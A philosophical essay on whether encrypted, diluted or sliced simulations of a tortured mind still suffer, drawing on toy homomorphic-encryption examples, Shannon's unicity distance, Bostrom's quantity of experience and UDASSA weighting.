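A torturer could encrypt Smith instead of fitting clamps, and argue that nobody can find him in the machine's memory. In asr's last two scenarios, a machine plays back encrypted brain states, first under a cipher whose short key is lost and then under a one-time pad. Commenters added a case in which the machine runs the whole simulation on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. These cases differ, though people often treat them alike because the memory looks like random noise in all of them. The data still contains one particular brain history when the short key is lost, but not when the pad is lost. The encrypted simulation also differs from both playbacks because each of its states produces the next.

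### What a lost key leaves behind

A one-time pad only flips bits, so applying it a second time recovers the data. Suppose the encrypted bits are 1011. The key 0110 turns them into 1101, and the key 1111 turns them into 0100. There are 16 four-bit keys, and each one turns 1011 into a different four-bit message, so without the key, 1011 could stand for any of them.

The same is true of the 1.2 exabytes in asr's recording. One pad of that length turns the bytes into ten seconds of agony, another into ten seconds of bliss, and another into a film.

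A short key allows far fewer readings. AES with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and nearly all of the wrong ones turn the data into noise. In 1949, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much encrypted text it takes before only one decryption is likely to make sense. This amount is the unicity distance:

U = H / D

H is the number of random bits in the key, and D is the redundancy of each symbol, the number of bits it could carry minus the number it does carry. An English letter could carry 4.7 bits but carries about 1.5, so D is about 3.2. With a 128-bit key, U is about 128 / 3.2, or 40 letters.

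The formula comes from counting wrong keys. Only about one in 2^(nD) strings of n letters is sensible English, so about 2^(H − nD) wrong keys should produce sensible English by chance. The expected number is one for 40 letters and 2^−128 for 80 letters, so at 80 letters almost certainly no wrong key does.

Brain states are much longer than that. Even if only one bit in a thousand were predictable from the others, the unicity distance for a 128-bit key would be 128,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. A single timestep of Smith's brain takes up 120 terabytes. asr stipulated that the lost key leaves only one valid decryption, which is almost certainly true for a cipher like AES. A one-time pad never reaches its unicity distance, because the key grows as fast as the data.

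Commenters suspected that as the key gets longer, a happy brain eventually becomes a possible reading too. Shannon's reasoning shows that this happens only when the key is almost as long as the recording. If the simulation is deterministic and its inputs are fixed, the starting state determines all ten seconds. The starting state has about 10^15 bits and the recording about 10^19, so at most 2^(10^15) of the 2^(10^19) possible recordings are valid runs. If wrong keys give random-looking results, a key of k bits should produce about 2^(k + 10^15 − 10^19) false runs, a number that stays far below one until the key is 99.99% as long as the recording. With a one-time pad as long as the recording, every valid run is a possible reading.

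### Unreadable and empty

For anyone trying to read the bytes, the important change comes at the other end of the series. A computer that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Making the key longer than that makes no practical difference.

asr called the one-time-pad scenario innocuous, and noted that no practical algorithm can distinguish its bytes from those under the lost key. If "innocuous" means that nobody can read any suffering in the bytes, both scenarios qualify. But a locked torture chamber would qualify too, if nobody could look inside. If it means that the bytes are no more a record of Smith's agony than of anything else, only the pad qualifies. That is a better reason to accept premise 5, and it doesn't apply to the lost key.

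One commenter proposed that the mind is in the bits and the key together, so deleting the key deletes the mind to a degree that depends on how hard the key is to recover. The commenter also acknowledged that if only one key fits, deleting it loses no information, because a search would eventually find it. These claims are hard to combine, because how hard a key is to recover depends on the available computers. Building a faster computer would therefore partly restore Smith's mind, even though no information had been lost.

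The idea works better for the pad, since the encrypted bytes and the pad together determine one history. But the two are interchangeable, so given 1011 and 0110, nothing shows which is the pad. The torturer could write the pad to memory instead and leave the encrypted bytes on a shelf, and it's hard to see why either string would hurt Smith while the other sat on the shelf.

Anyone who thinks a replay contains no victim can dismiss both scenarios without considering the encryption. One commenter who took this view admitted to "some real uncertainty" about running the original simulation under homomorphic encryption.

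### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted data. RSA, a widely used cipher, shows how this is possible. In its textbook form, you encrypt a number by raising it to a fixed power and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. In this example, the power is 3 and the modulus is 33.

- 2³ = 8, so 2 becomes 8.
- 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, so 4 becomes 31.
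- 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17.
- 8³ = 512, which also leaves a remainder of 17, so 17 is the encryption of 8.

Someone who sees only 8 and 31 can therefore calculate 17, the encryption of 2 × 4, without knowing any of the original numbers. The owner of the secret key, the exponent 7, can raise 17 to the seventh power and get a remainder of 8. The method works because a³ × b³ = (ab)³. It fails for addition because 8 + 31 leaves a remainder of 6, but the encryption of 2 + 4 is 18.

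A fully homomorphic scheme allows both addition and multiplication, which are enough for any computation. If x and y are bits, xy is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x flips x. These two operations suffice to build any digital circuit. Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009.

A later version by Marten van Dijk, Gentry and others uses ordinary whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit, you add a small even number and a multiple of p to it. To decrypt, you divide by p and check whether the remainder is odd or even. If p is 101, a 1 could become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and a 0 could become 0 + 4 + 505 = 509.

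- 714 + 509 = 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11. This is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the sum of the two bits.
- 714 × 509 = 363,426, which leaves a remainder of 28. This is even, so it decrypts to 0, their product.

The small even numbers are noise that keeps outsiders from working out p, but the noise grows. If we multiply the product by 714 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196. This is more than 101, so the actual remainder is 95, and the machine gets a 1 where it should have a 0.

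Gentry dealt with this problem using a method he called bootstrapping. Since decryption is a computation, the machine can carry it out on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise, without ever revealing the bit. The machine can repeat this for as long as the computation lasts. As *Representation biases* (2025) explains, each step produces an encrypted state that decrypts to the corresponding step of the original computation. The process is still too slow for many practical uses.

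In a mailing-list post, Resch (2017) imagined replacing every addition and multiplication in an emulation of his brain with its encrypted counterpart. He would give the encrypted brain state to somebody else, who would compute a year of its life and send back the result for him to decrypt, giving him his brain as it would be a year later. Resch saw a difficulty whether or not the emulation was conscious. If it was, it had access to its own mental states without knowing the key. If it wasn't, it was a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing.

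The access isn't very mysterious. The machine in the example correctly multiplied a 1 by a 0 without any means of distinguishing them. Neurons likewise respond to one another without a neuroscientist's account of what their firing means.

### What survives at each gate

Every logic gate in the plain simulation has a counterpart in the encrypted one, and each bit of Smith's brain state has its own encrypted number in its own part of memory. Each encrypted gate would give the correct encrypted output for any combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur. The encrypted simulation therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for performing the original computation, provided the decoding map may include the secret key. *The Cacophony Hypothesis* also counts it as a valid simulation, even though nobody without the key can read it.

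Unlike a replay, the encrypted Smith would also react to outside interference. In many schemes, anyone can encrypt new data with a public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it. A stranger could use the public key to give Smith a simulated painkiller. His pain would stop, if he had any, but the stranger would never see the effect.

Encryption does change how the machine handles choices. A plain program can test whether a neuron has reached its threshold and then skip whatever it doesn't need. The encrypted program can't see the result of the test, so it calculates both outcomes, a and b, and combines them as

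t × a + (1 − t) × b

where t is the encrypted result. If t is 1, the second term disappears and a remains.

This makes it harder to raise Maudlin's objection about idle parts. His machine Olympia had idle copies of Klara, ready to take over if the input wasn't the expected one. An encrypted Olympia would have to run every copy and multiply the unwanted results by zero, because the information about which copies were needed would be encrypted too. Someone who thinks only active causes matter would then have no idle parts to object to. But the unwanted results may matter as well. If the program has one branch where the torture continues and another where it stops, the machine has to calculate Smith's response to both before it discards one. For a single neuron, this is probably too little to worry about, but for a whole brain over several seconds, it might amount to another experience.

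Kanai and Ma suggest a stricter test. They distinguish implementing a computation from realizing it intrinsically. A system does the latter only if the computational states are real distinctions in the system, not groupings an observer has chosen. In an ordinary chip, slightly different voltages near 5 have much the same effect on the next gate, so it makes sense to group them as a 1. In the encrypted machine, 714 and 104 both encrypt 1, because dividing them by 101 leaves odd remainders. But they lead to different numbers at the next step, and the machine never responds to all the encryptions of 1 in a single visible way.

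Different encryptions of the same bit still have something in common, because replacing one with another never changes what the later numbers decrypt to, as long as the noise is under control. This follows from the machine's arithmetic and would be true even if nobody had ever known the key. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) also requires any property relevant to consciousness to survive relabellings that preserve the system's structure. Encryption is more than a relabelling because each bit has many possible encryptions, but decrypting the states does recover the original structure.

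A functionalist could insist that the encrypted simulation has Smith's pain only if all the encryptions of 1 have a similar physical effect on the next gate. Since they don't, the simulation would lack his pain, regardless of who knew the key. But the functionalist would need to explain why similar effects matter to Smith if his simulated neurons influence one another correctly without them.

### A key in another galaxy

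Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with a thought experiment about a homomorphically encrypted simulation of a brain. The simulation runs here, but the only copy of the decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the machine seems to turn random strings into other random strings. Does the simulation produce any consciousness here?

Aaronson's tentative answer relies on his proposal that conscious systems amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. He points out that we can't assume these fluctuations would be encrypted, so they would leak information and the thought experiment might not work. But an ordinary computer doesn't meet his condition even without encryption, so his proposal gives no reason to think the encrypted brain lacks something that the plain simulation has.

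Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a related case by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has it read the emails. If the upload is conscious, it seems to see the unencrypted text. Extracting what it learned would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Alice could run the computation in reverse to return to her body, but she would forget what she had read.

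In a comment on Aaronson's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the encrypted Alice experiences nothing. On her theory, a universe runs a program only if its physical history would have been different had the program's outputs been different, judged by Alice's own model of the world. Alice can't predict how her behaviour would affect the encrypted memory, because it looks random to her whatever she does. The program therefore isn't running, unless perhaps she knows the key or can break the encryption.

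But the memory would have been different, even though Alice couldn't have said how. Applied to Smith, the theory also implies that telling him the key could bring his agony into existence, which seems implausible.

Matt Leifer, another commenter, suggested encrypting everyone who wanted to know what Alice had read. They could then talk to her inside the encryption and find out. She would be as easy for them to understand as anybody else, so the fact that outsiders can't read her is poor evidence that she isn't there.

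### Moving the key and destroying it

Jessica Taylor (jessicata on LessWrong) makes a more systematic argument in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025). She assumes that computers can be conscious and that secure homomorphic encryption is possible. Most cryptographers believe the second assumption, but nobody has proved it. From these assumptions, she argues for three claims.

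1. Encrypting a conscious simulation doesn't make it unconscious if the key is at hand.
2. Moving the key away doesn't make it unconscious either.
3. Nor does destroying the key once it is far away.

To support the first claim, jessicata imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers and decrypts only their finished work. If encryption removed experience, the company could produce papers about consciousness without any consciousness being involved. She thinks this would be getting something from nothing, since the encryption is only an extra layer between the program and the hardware.

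To support the second claim, she imagines moving the key one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. Anyone who rejects the claim has to say that experience stops at some distance or fades as the key moves away. Yet the company could send the key away, run the workers, bring the key back and still collect the papers.

The third claim depends on locality, the idea that what somebody feels here shouldn't depend on an event a light-year away that has no effect here. It would also be strange if destroying the key ended the experience and a lucky guess at the key restored it, because guessing keys is nothing like thinking the worker's thoughts.

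The arguments about distance and destruction would also apply to a replay under a one-time pad. Suppose we put the pad next to the machine, then carry it away and burn it. Nothing near the machine changes. If Smith suffered while the pad was there, he must still be suffering after it is gone, when the bytes fit every possible history. If that is absurd, the bytes never contained his suffering, even when the pad was beside them. So locality can show that what later happens to the pad makes no difference, but we need another reason to think there was a mind to begin with.

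The encrypted simulation, unlike the one-time pad, provides such a reason. Resch chooses a short key before the year begins, so it can't contain a year of thoughts that nobody has had yet. The thoughts in the decrypted file must come from the machine's work. A one-time pad contributes as many bits as the encrypted recording does, and the machine that plays the recording does no such work.

### Whether physics has to reveal the mind

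jessicata concludes that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even when its key no longer exists. It then knows what it is experiencing, but someone who knew the complete present state of the physical world couldn't work this out in any reasonable time, even with a quantum computer. She sums this up as "mind exceeds physics, epistemically". By "reality" she means whatever ultimately exists, which may include more than physics describes, and she sees three possibilities.

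- Mind exceeds reality. Even someone who knew everything about reality, and had all its computing power, couldn't efficiently work out what the encrypted mind is experiencing.
- Reality has more computing power than physics. Whatever our universe runs on can efficiently work out the experience, although nothing inside our universe can. Similarly, creatures in a simulated Game of Life universe might protect their messages with RSA, and we could read them with a quantum computer.
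- Reality contains more information than physics. Some facts about the encrypted mind exist in addition to the microscopic physical facts, and they make the experience efficient to calculate.

She finds the first possibility the least intuitive. The other two imply that strict physicalism, the view that reality contains nothing beyond physics, is false.

J Bostock replied that the first possibility is the most intuitive, because there is no reason knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents efficient to compute. Another commenter compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The physical state of the air and light determines how the rainbow looks, even if nobody could efficiently calculate its appearance from a list of particles.

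These replies rely on the difference between determining a fact and making it easy to find. Even if the mental supervenes on the physical, calculating the mental from the physical could take any amount of time. The product of two 1,000-digit primes determines its prime factors, just as 33 determines 3 and 11, even though nobody could find the larger factors. A public key usually determines its secret key in the same way, so losing the secret key hides the encrypted mind without making its contents indeterminate.

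jessicata accepts that supervenience doesn't require an efficient calculation. Her concern is that some process must produce an experience, so if the calculation is hard, it ought to be happening somewhere. But the machine has already produced the mind's thoughts, gate by gate, in a reasonable time. The hard calculation is the one an outsider would need to translate them without the key, and the machine doesn't need a translation to take its next step.

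Adele Lopez suggested setting consciousness aside and considering a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and draws simple conclusions about them. Encryption would make the robot's knowledge just as hard to read, and it would do the same to a company's payroll total. jessicata accepts the comparison and takes it as evidence that microscopic physics leaves out other high-level facts too. But few people would give up physicalism because of an encrypted payroll, and the argument gives no further reason to do so when the encrypted data are a mind.

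### Two people in the same numbers

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use homomorphic encryption to argue that no simulation has the experiences of the person it simulates. They simplify the whole-number scheme by leaving out the noise. You encrypt a bit by adding a multiple of the key and decrypt it by taking the remainder after dividing by the key. The same number can then stand for different bits under different keys.

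| Encrypted number | Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

If a machine multiplies 16 by 10, it gets 160. Under the key 3, it has multiplied 1 by 1 to get 1, and under the key 5, it has multiplied 1 by 0 to get 0. In a longer example, Wegloop and Vach put nine encrypted bits through a small circuit and get −1,223,600,000, which correctly decrypts to 1 under the key 3 and to 0 under the key 5.

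With larger keys, the same encrypted file could show a simulated man either a video of somebody asking him his name or a video of a cat playing with yarn, depending on which key is used.

1. Assume that systems with the same outward behaviour have the same experiences.
2. Encrypting the first video, running the machine and decrypting with the first key gives the man's answer to the question, so the run involves the experience of being asked his name.
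3. Doing the same with the second video and the second key gives his reaction to the cat, so the run involves the experience of watching the cat.
4. The machine receives the same numbers and does the same thing with them both times, so the experience must be the same.
5. These are different experiences, so the assumption is false.

They consider the possibility that the experience depends on how the encrypted file was made. In that case, they say, nobody could know which of many identical files would produce the intended experience, so it would still be impossible to simulate an experience deliberately.

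The fourth step shows only that both runs involve the same experiences in total, not that there is just one. Wegloop and Vach themselves note that the machine could handle two video calls at once, with no more steps than the encrypted program needs for one. Someone with both keys would have to combine the callers' data into shared numbers, but each simulated man would then respond to his own caller. If the first caller told a joke, only the first man would laugh. A functionalist can conclude that the machine is simulating two people, just as it would be if it switched rapidly between two ordinary programs.

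Many functionalists would also reject the assumption in the first step. Anyone who thinks Block's lookup table feels nothing already denies that the same outward behaviour guarantees the same experience. Wegloop and Vach acknowledge there could be other reasons to attribute experiences to a simulation, so their title is more general than their argument supports.

They consider the reply that both experiences occur, which they take to mean that a computation produces every experience it can be interpreted as simulating. They object that almost any physical process would then produce a huge number of experiences, and give the example of a shaking box of sand. We choose n of the 2n measurable bits describing the grains so that they match the simulation's input at the start and its output at the end. But recording which bits we chose takes nearly 2n bits, about as much information as the input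 and output contain together. The output is therefore already contained in our choice of bits, which works for only one occasion. Limiting the length of decoding maps would exclude the sand but still allow two short keys.

*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023) similarly argues that if a computer could think of one number, it would also be thinking of every other number within a range. But the paper says extracting the others takes "a very expensive computation", so a limit on maps would exclude them too.

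Packing more people into each number also makes the numbers longer. A number that carries an independent bit for each of a thousand people must be able to take 2^1,000 different values, so it must be at least a thousand bits long. Gentry's method doesn't support a commenter's suggestion, under asr's post, that with a long enough key one encrypted simulation could contain every possible history with little extra computation. The machine relies on an encrypted copy of one particular key, and other keys should give meaningless output. The simplified scheme avoids this restriction by leaving out the noise used in encryption, but Wegloop and Vach admit that this makes it insecure.

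A torturer could still use the simplified scheme to encode a happy man in the same numbers as Smith. Visitors given only the happy man's key would see him enjoying himself, while the same multiplications computed Smith's response to every blow.

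## Whether an encoded or diluted mind counts for less

Most of the answers so far imply that a process either contains Smith's suffering or doesn't. SquirrelInHell, who withdrew the paradox about adding rocks to the victim, settled on an intermediate answer. According to a comment under *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, a programmer can dilute the information about the torture as much as he likes, and doing so reduces the torture's moral weight "by an appropriate factor".

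### From the victim to a checked pattern

SquirrelInHell reached this view after trying to defend the paradox with a challenge. The challenge starts with two simulations, one that certainly isn't conscious, such as one whose data form a regular checked pattern, and one that you object to. A parameter blends them, running from 0 for the first to 1 for the second. At what value does consciousness appear?

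The linear rule F(x, y) = (x + y, y) shows how the victim's states can be recovered from such a blend. Let the pattern be (1, 0), which F leaves unchanged, and the victim be (3, 1). A blend that is one tenth victim starts at (1.2, 0.1), and one step takes it to (1.3, 0.1). If we subtract nine tenths of the pattern, which is (0.9, 0), and multiply by ten, we get (4, 1), the victim's correct next state. The same method works for a blend that is one millionth victim. With exact arithmetic, the blend contains the victim's whole history unless the victim's share is zero, so there is a sharp boundary at zero.

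A real machine stores a limited number of digits. If it stores six decimal places, a blend that is one millionth victim preserves her numbers only to the nearest whole unit, and a blend that is one billionth victim preserves nothing. Each time her share is halved, every one of her numbers loses one binary digit. This does dilute her, but it also makes the answer less accurate. Adding rocks doesn't dilute her this way, because the sum keeps all her digits. As one commenter pointed out, computing the sum takes more work than computing the victim alone, because it contains both worlds.

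If dilution means reducing the share of the machine's work that concerns the victim, then a torturer could halve Smith's pain by running an equally large payroll calculation on the same computer. Torturing a second person there would also make Smith's torture less bad.

Aaronson describes a clearer case of dilution, which he calls the Vaidman brain. A quantum computer asks a simulated brain a yes-or-no question. On each attempt, the branch that runs the simulation gets an amplitude of ε, and the computer makes 1/ε attempts. If the brain would answer "yes", each attempt runs the simulation with probability ε², so the total probability is (1/ε) × ε² = ε. With ε = 0.001, the total probability of running the simulation over a thousand attempts is one in a thousand, yet the outside world still learns the answer. Aaronson asks whether the whole system was conscious or only that small fraction of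 the quantum state. If only the fraction was, it makes sense to count the experience for less, because most people already think a one-in-a-thousand chance of agony is less bad than certain agony. This reasoning doesn't carry over to an ordinary computer that adds rocks to its data, because adding rocks provides no such probability.

### Intensity, quantity and determinacy

As evidence that consciousness comes in degrees, hairyfigment cited falling asleep, working outside noises into a dream, and driving long distances in a trance. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, warns that such examples are complicated because whatever else changes, what the experience is like changes too. At least three things might come in degrees.

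- Intensity is how strong an experience feels. A scald hurts more than a scratch.
- Quantity is how much of an experience there is. If two people have exactly the same headache, there is twice as much pain as if one of them had it, though neither feels any worse.
- Determinacy is how far there is a definite answer to whether any experience is present. A man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald.

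The disguise can't make the pain less intense. The machine gives the right answer only because the subtraction produces the state of someone who has been in agony for an hour and remembers it. If she had felt only a twinge, she would be badly wrong about her own pain. Chalmers found that kind of error implausible in a person with half their neurons replaced.

If there is no definite answer to whether Smith is in pain, it doesn't follow that his pain counts half as much, or that it should be discounted by any other factor. It may instead be indeterminate whether the torturer has done something terrible.

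SquirrelInHell's solution therefore requires the victim to have the same agony but a smaller quantity of it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats as open the closely related question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

### A fraction of a mind

Bostrom argued that such differences in the quantity of experience can exist. He first defended duplication, the view that identical brains each have their own experience, against unification, the view that they share one. He thought the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance produces every possible brain state somewhere. If unification were true, nobody could ever cause pain, because every possible pain would exist anyway. Under unification, your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never occurred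 anywhere else, and stop at 10:34.

On a mailing list, Bruno Marchal (2008) dismissed the ethical part of this argument as "wishful thinking". He thought ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. But this reply also depends on a quantity of experience, measured by relative frequency instead of the number of brains.

To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagined a copper-wire computer that simulates a mind. Someone splits every wire lengthwise with an insulating sheet, then moves the halves apart. Before the sheet goes in, current can flow around a blockage in one half by crossing to the other. Once it is in, each half responds to its own inputs regardless of the other, so Bostrom concluded that the second mind appears when the sheet is inserted.

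Insulating the components one at a time, with the signals rejoining after each, duplicates only single logic gates, which are too simple to have experiences. If the insulated stretches grow, some eventually become large enough to support their own experience. Part of the original experience then occurs twice, but each repeated part is a complete copy.

This reasoning answers Aaronson's question about how many minds there are when a computer runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. The answer is one if the computer votes after every operation and three if it votes only at the end.

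It also suggests that suffering wouldn't fade evenly in asr's mixture of calculated and stored timesteps. If a coin toss decides whether the machine calculates each step or loads it, the calculated steps come in runs that average two milliseconds. Suppose that loading a stored state interrupts the calculation, and that an experience needs a tenth of a second of unbroken calculation, or 100 steps in a row. Ten seconds would almost certainly contain no such run, so Smith would feel nothing even though half the steps were calculated.

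Bostrom's fractions come from unreliable components. If logic gates each give the right output 99% of the time, a thousand operations all go right about once in 23,000 attempts. Does such a lucky run perform the computation?

If a computer running a mind has unreliable logic gates that all happen to give the right outputs, whether the computation took place depends on why the gates are unreliable. If each contains a sound mechanism that a separate device sometimes disables, and the device never did so during the run, the computation took place. If the device disabled some gates and their random outputs happened to be right, the run only imitated the computation. But a gate might be unreliable by nature, with no sound mechanism underneath. We can then imagine a series of lucky runs, on gates that range from perfectly reliable to purely random. The experience can't disappear piece by piece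 along the series, because within each run every part of the computation is equally unreliable, and Bostrom found a sudden cutoff implausible. He concluded that a run might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind. A pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 feels the same, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

Bostrom acknowledged that one could instead call it indeterminate whether the computation took place. He suggested that we might then use fractions to make our concept of a mind more precise. That is harder to accept if the fraction determines how bad an act is, because the badness would then depend partly on how we choose to refine a word. Bostrom himself had insisted that no "arbitrary verbal convention" could settle whether copying a brain in pain creates more pain.

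Bostrom also used the idea of fractional quantities of experience to answer Chalmers's argument about fading qualia. If replacing neurons with chips reduced only the quantity of experience, the person would have nothing to notice. But Chalmers's chips respond as reliably as the neurons did, so Bostrom's example of unreliable gates gives us no reason to expect any reduction. It also gives us no reason to count an encrypted Smith for less, because the encrypted gates work as reliably as plain ones. The same is true of the sum with the rocks.

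### Slicing a computer made of water

Another thought experiment, the slicing problem, divides a computer by adding only a sheet. The computer runs on water, with a stream in a pipe standing for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two jets point towards each other above a cup that leads to the output. If both are running, they collide and fall into the cup. If only one is running, it shoots past the cup and into a drain. Swapping the drain and the output makes a gate that gives 1 when exactly one jet is running, and these two gates are enough to build any digital circuit.

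The gates have the same shape from front to back, so a thin sheet can slide in along the flow and divide every pipe and gate into two working halves. Dye in the front half never reaches the back. Pressing a button inserts the sheet, and pressing it again removes it.

Suppose the computer is simulating Smith's torture. If duplication is true, pressing the button doubles the agony, although the amount of water stays the same. Adding more sheets would keep doubling the agony until the streams were too thin to flow. Removing the sheets would merge all the victims into one.

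If identical halves share one experience, the sheet makes no difference, but we have to decide what happens when the halves start to diverge. If the slightest difference creates a second victim, disturbing a little water does what the sheet did before. If the difference has to reach a threshold, a tiny disturbance at that threshold has the same effect. If the second victim appears by degrees, it's unclear which half contributes the extra fraction. The view also has a perverse moral implication. If three people are suffering in slightly different ways, making their states identical would leave only one sufferer, which might even justify hurting the person in least pain until their state matched the others'.

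### Weighting by description length

The slicing problem would disappear if each half counted for half as much as the whole. This is roughly the result of a theory called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to a wiki page titled *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011.

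Hal Finney explains the theory in *Summary of UDASSA*. If a universal Turing machine is fed random bits as its program, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so the weight of any output is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under the self-selection assumption, you treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with weightier moments more likely to be drawn.

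Finney suspected that the main programs for experiences like ours have two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. Two observers in the same universe can share the first part, so their relative weights depend on the length of the second. An observer who takes k more bits to locate has 2^−k times the weight of the other. Exact copies of an observer add to that observer's total weight.

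A description of a mind in the water computer can point to the front half or the back half whether or not the sheet is in place, so slicing leaves the total weight unchanged. But this also means that a thicker computer counts for more. Suppose you are a simulation on a computer two atoms thick. You can either move to a computer one atom thick or let a coin toss decide whether your current one is switched off. Both options halve your expected weight, so you should be indifferent if only weight matters, but most people would much rather move. A defender of this view could locate the computer as a whole instead of pointing to one of its layers. Thickness would then hardly matter, but the weight would depend on how the locating program works.

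UDASSA is about what you should expect to experience, and using it to decide how much someone's pain matters is a further step. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* (2022) defends that step, proposing that what matters is the total simplicity of good and bad experiences, not their number. One attraction of weighting experiences by simplicity is that the weights can have a finite sum even if the universe contains infinitely many people. But Carlsmith complains in the essay that proposals for comparing infinite outcomes tend to be sensitive to arbitrary or seemingly irrelevant things, and this one is. If your location takes ten more bits to specify than your neighbour's, your pain counts for less than a thousandth as much as theirs. Someone who lives near an easily described landmark might count for more than someone in an ordinary street.

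Dai later abandoned UDASSA for another approach. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, described UDASSA as flawed but useful as a step towards a more general account of rationality.

### Losing the key and finding it again

If the description of an encrypted mind has to include the key, each extra bit in the key halves the mind's weight.

| Extra bits | Weight relative to the plain version |
|---|---|
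| 1 | 1/2 |
| 20 | About 10^−6 |
| 128 | About 3 × 10^−39 |
| 256 | About 10^−77 |
| 10^19, for a one-time pad | 2^−(10^19) |

With a 256-bit key, a torturer would need about 10^77 runs to produce as much suffering as one unencrypted run. A machine repeating Smith's ten seconds since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^16 runs.

The last row also addresses the worry that, because the pad allows 2^(10^19) different readings of the same bytes, their total weight might be significant even if each counts for almost nothing. By asr's figures, at most 2^(10^15) of the readings are valid brain histories, so their combined weight is at most 2^(10^15 − 10^19). Strictly speaking, Premise 5 would be false, but the error would be far too small to matter.

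For a short key, though, the shortest description of the mind may not contain the key. A program could instead try every key until one produced a coherent brain. It would need a test for coherence, but the test's length doesn't depend on the key's, so making the key longer than the test would reduce the mind's weight no further. We could prevent this by penalizing slow programs, for example by adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. Trying 2^256 keys would then add about 256 bits, the same as writing the key down. But Smith's simulation never carries out that search, so we would need to explain why the difficulty of the search affects how much he suffers.

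The program could also read the key from the universe it has generated. Suppose somebody wrote the key on a note within the cubic kilometre around the machine, during the year of the torture. Picking out one cubic centimetre of that space takes about 50 bits, and picking out one second of that year takes about 25. If reading the note takes few extra bits, the weight is about 2^−75, or 3 × 10^−23, which is more than 10^53 times the weight in the table. Burning the note afterwards doesn't change this weight, because the program can specify a time before the fire.

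*Summary of UDASSA* treats time, like space, as a relation between parts of a pattern. On that view, losing a key doesn't reduce anyone's pain. But if someone guesses the key a century later and writes it down somewhere easier to find, the torture gains weight and so becomes worse, long after it ended.

Alternatively, the weight could depend on whether anybody has the key now. Losing the key would then instantly make Smith's pain 10^77 times smaller, and finding it would restore the pain, although Smith's decrypted reports would be the same throughout. The argument about moving and destroying a key applies here too, because shrinking a pain that much from a light-year away is as strange as ending it from there.

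The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Finney points out that changing the universal Turing machine changes them by at most a constant factor. But that factor can easily be 2^256. In a language with Smith's key built in, the encrypted Smith would have a short description, and the unencrypted one might need a longer one. Anyone who claims that encryption reduces suffering therefore has to explain why one language is the right one for measuring it.

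A commenter on asr's post asked how a system could contribute less to what Smith should expect to feel, and the weighting helps answer this. If his enemies make a plain, happy copy of him and an encrypted, tortured one, he should expect to be the happy one. But if they make only the tortured copy, there is no other copy to compare it with, so the weighting gives him no comfort. The theory also assigns weights to separate moments without specifying which of them will be his.

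### Why fading is not enough

hairyfigment also had a simpler objection to the interpolation challenge, which was that blends can't tell us anything new about a simulation that we already know to contain torture.

That objection and an appeal to degrees both leave the invariance argument unanswered, because neither identifies anything relevant that the rocks or the encryption change. In the withdrawal note, SquirrelInHell says the solution combines degrees of consciousness with an "information-theoretic approach". Only the information-theoretic part can answer the invariance argument, by claiming that a mind counts for less when information about it is harder to extract. This denies premise 4, since it makes how a machine encodes its states morally relevant. If consciousness comes in degrees, the loss can be gradual, but that doesn't explain why a person would suffer less because they are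 harder to find.

Even if such simulations counted for much less, they might not be safe to run. One commenter thought that cases near the boundary matter least because they are so hard to decide. Another replied that if people start running simulations, they will probably run many. If each simulation of Smith's torture had a thousandth of the usual moral weight, a million of them would be as bad as torturing him a thousand times.

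## From experience to wrongdoing

The claim that a million faint tortures add up to a thousand full ones is partly a moral claim. Two of the five premises are also moral claims. One is that Smith's torture matters because of its effect on him, and the other is that writing the one-time-pad states to memory doesn't matter. asr took both for granted.

### What the judgment of innocence is worth

It seems that writing random bytes can't matter, in large part because of how the act is described. Someone could also accurately describe Smith's torture as sodium and potassium ions crossing membranes. That description leaves out the pain, so a listener who heard nothing else would have no reason to object.

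A judgment that something is harmless is good evidence only if we would be less likely to make it when somebody was being hurt. People who hear only about ions will call the process harmless whether it happens in a tortured brain or a dish of salt water. People who hear only that a machine is adding numbers will likewise call the process harmless whether or not it hurts somebody.

Carrying out a computation by hand wouldn't tell you whether it produces pain. Maudlin imagines a man in a room who carries out a toothache program by hand, and nobody expects the man's tooth to hurt. If the program produces a toothache, the pain belongs to a separate mind. A clerk who worked through the sum of the victim and the rocks could therefore sincerely report that he felt nothing.

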